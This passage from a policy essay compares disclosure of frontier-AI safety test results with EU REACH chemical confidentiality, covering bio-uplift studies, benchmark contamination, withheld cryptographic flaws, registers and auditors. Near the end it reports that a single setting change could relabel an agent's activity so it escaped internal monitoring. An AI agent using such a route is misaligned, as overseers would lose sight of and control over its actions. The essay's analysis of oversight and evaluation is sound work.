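| **Result:** the research question, participants' backgrounds, model version, filter settings, both pass rates and the main limitations | Everyone; the developer cannot claim confidentiality | Readers need it to judge the conclusion, and it does not teach anyone to grow a virus |
| **Summary:** how the virologists marked the plans, how often they agreed, and how staff taught participants to use the model | Everyone, unless the regulator accepts a claim | Most of it is harmless, but some techniques could help attackers or competitors |
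| **Test items:** the marking list, participants' plans and their conversations with the model | The regulator and reviewers it has vetted | The marking list sets out what an amateur has to get right, and publishing it could spoil the test |

The public part has to include the pass rates and the number of participants because readers can use them to calculate the uncertainty. The model raised the pass rate by 20 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is:

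√(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 30 + 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 30) = 0.1, or 10 percentage points

An approximate 95 per cent confidence interval therefore runs from 0 to 40 percentage points. The developer's phrase "limited help" could fit the lower end of that range but not the upper end.

If the developer claims confidentiality for how its staff taught participants to use the model, the regulator could let it withhold the exact prompts but make it publish how many hours staff spent on them. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers may be able to disclose hours, although its experts disagreed about how much to publish about such techniques. The Forum is more cautious about the rest of the summary, and would keep detailed methods for tests like this one within trusted networks or fully private. For the marking list, the developer could publish one entry with the virus and the key steps blacked out. McCaslin and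 colleagues accept heavily redacted examples as long as they still show how hard the task is.

The decision is harder if 27 of the 30 novices pass with the model's help. When a model crosses a danger threshold, the Forum would accept a developer publishing little more than the overall level of risk. It reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims its model *lacks* a dangerous ability.

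REACH does nearly the opposite with chemical names, protecting the names of supposedly harmless substances more than those of hazardous ones. This makes sense for chemicals, because a painter who learns that an additive causes allergies can wear gloves or buy another paint. But people can't protect themselves from a virus by avoiding the AI model that helped someone grow it.

Still, an exemption for bad results would hide the results that matter most to public debate. A better rule would let the developer delay publication for a few weeks while it strengthens its filters, and then require it to publish the pass rates.

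### Why AI tests are harder to publish

Chemical registrants often follow standard test guidelines. If a dossier cites the guideline for a 90-day rat study, a toxicologist knows roughly what the laboratory did, even without the summary. AI developers have no comparable set of agreed tests, and they sometimes alter tests that others developed. McCaslin and colleagues cite a published biology benchmark that OpenAI changed from multiple-choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic.

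A change like this can alter the score even if the model is the same. Suppose a model knows the answers to 47 of 100 questions. It scores 47 per cent if the questions are open-ended. If each question has four options and the model guesses the rest, its expected score is:

47 + (53 ÷ 4) = about 60 per cent

McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which they treat a score below 60 per cent on a multiple-choice test as strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level laboratory skills. A reader who didn't know the test was multiple-choice could easily draw the wrong conclusion from the score. Some of what REACH would count as method therefore belongs in the part that developers must always publish.

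Publishing the questions themselves can ruin a test. If a model knows half the answers on a 50-question test and then learns 20 of the questions and answers from the internet, its expected score rises from 50 per cent to:

(20 + 30 × 0.5) ÷ 50 = 70 per cent

The developer might think the model had become dangerous, or dismiss a later, genuine warning as memorisation. Chemical testing doesn't have this problem, because publishing the protocol for a rat study doesn't change how rats respond in later studies.

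The two fields also differ in who is harmed by disclosure. If ECHA publishes a trade secret, the registrant loses money, so it has a strong incentive to claim confidentiality in advance. If an AI developer publishes a dangerous method, the victims will mostly be people outside the company. Developers may therefore redact more commercial information than they should while leaving hazardous information in. A regulator would need the power to order redactions as well as to refuse them.

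### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld the names of the affected algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

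The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's new post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. They urged others to switch to those standards and promised to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027. This is like publishing a substance's hazard and the guidance on its safe use under REACH while withholding its name and the study. The guidance is still useful, because organisations can start replacing their old cryptography without knowing which part of it is weak.

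Anthropic had been much more open a few months earlier, in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. Publication also lets outsiders check such work. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. Experts still need to check subtler results, such as the one on AES.

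The secrecy in December left the public with too little information to judge the threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026), a newsletter article, compares two US government notices of 2 December about the discoveries. In one, the National Security Agency called them "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In the other, the agency and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Both could be true, since a threat can be serious without being immediate, but the public couldn't tell. Bitcoin owners couldn't find out from the companies' statement whether the mathematics behind their signatures was affected.

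Withholding the methods was still reasonable while vulnerable systems remained in use, but the companies should have set a date for reconsidering it. They should not publish just because they have finished their own switch, since hospitals or small firms may take much longer. If the weaknesses affect encryption, publishing the methods could let people read old encrypted messages they had stored, even after everyone has switched. A regular review by a body independent of both companies would suit this case better than a fixed expiry date.

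### Who should see the evidence?

Hardly anyone wants developers to publish everything. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes a strong case for publishing more. It argues that general details of AI risks can be public without undermining security, especially if other models have already shown the same risks, and that "security through obscurity" will not work for AI. It also argues that journalists, campaigners and academics can help hold companies to account if they have the information.

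That phrase comes from computer security, where a company can usually repair a flaw once someone reports it. Nobody can repair the human body's vulnerability to a virus that way. But the report calls mainly for general details and accepts that some sensitive commercial information should go only to governments with good security. The cryptography case also partly supports the report's view of secrecy. If two companies found such weaknesses separately, others may find them too, so secrecy may help only for a while.

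*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a national register of the most advanced models. Developers would disclose the computing power and data they used, the tests they ran, and what they knew about the model's capabilities and risks. This information would be "confidential to the government only". Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, so the government could stop its use by suspending the registration. The proposal resembles REACH's principle of "no data, no market", although Hadfield compares the register with those for cars, pesticides and companies.

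With a confidential register, the public couldn't tell whether officials had understood the evidence or even read it. Hadfield answers that the register is meant to inform the government and help it build expertise, and that separate laws can require public transparency. This is a good answer where such laws exist. Without them, a government that wanted its AI companies to succeed could ignore a worrying result without the public knowing.

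Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to examine the confidential evidence. They argue that public transparency is not enough, because many details should stay secret and only experts can interpret them. Auditors would publish summarised or redacted reports and give full versions to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators work continuously inside the company, with access similar to that of employees, and publish detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could redact only narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information. The evaluators would control the text and say whether any redaction mattered to their conclusions.

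In an early trial of this access, a member of METR's staff spent three weeks in March 2026 testing how Anthropic monitored AI agents inside the company. Charnock and colleagues report that changing a single setting could relabel an agent's activity so that it escaped monitoring entirely. An outsider probably wouldn't have found this flaw by reading a published summary.

An evaluator that needs a company's permission to return may hesitate to criticise that company, and there are so few developers that the evaluator can't easily find another client. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and create a body to oversee the auditors. Charnock and colleagues also suggest rotating evaluators and making them wait before taking a job with a company they have assessed. They acknowledge that both measures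 are difficult when so few people have the necessary skills.

McCaslin and colleagues favour publishing as much as possible and redacting only hazardous or proprietary details. Their standard measures how completely a developer reports a test, not how good the test was, so a badly designed evaluation could fully meet it. They accept this because a complete report lets outsiders spot the bad design. If the flaw is in a redacted part, readers have to rely on a statement from the independent body that saw the original, and the reliability of that statement depends on the body's access and expertise.
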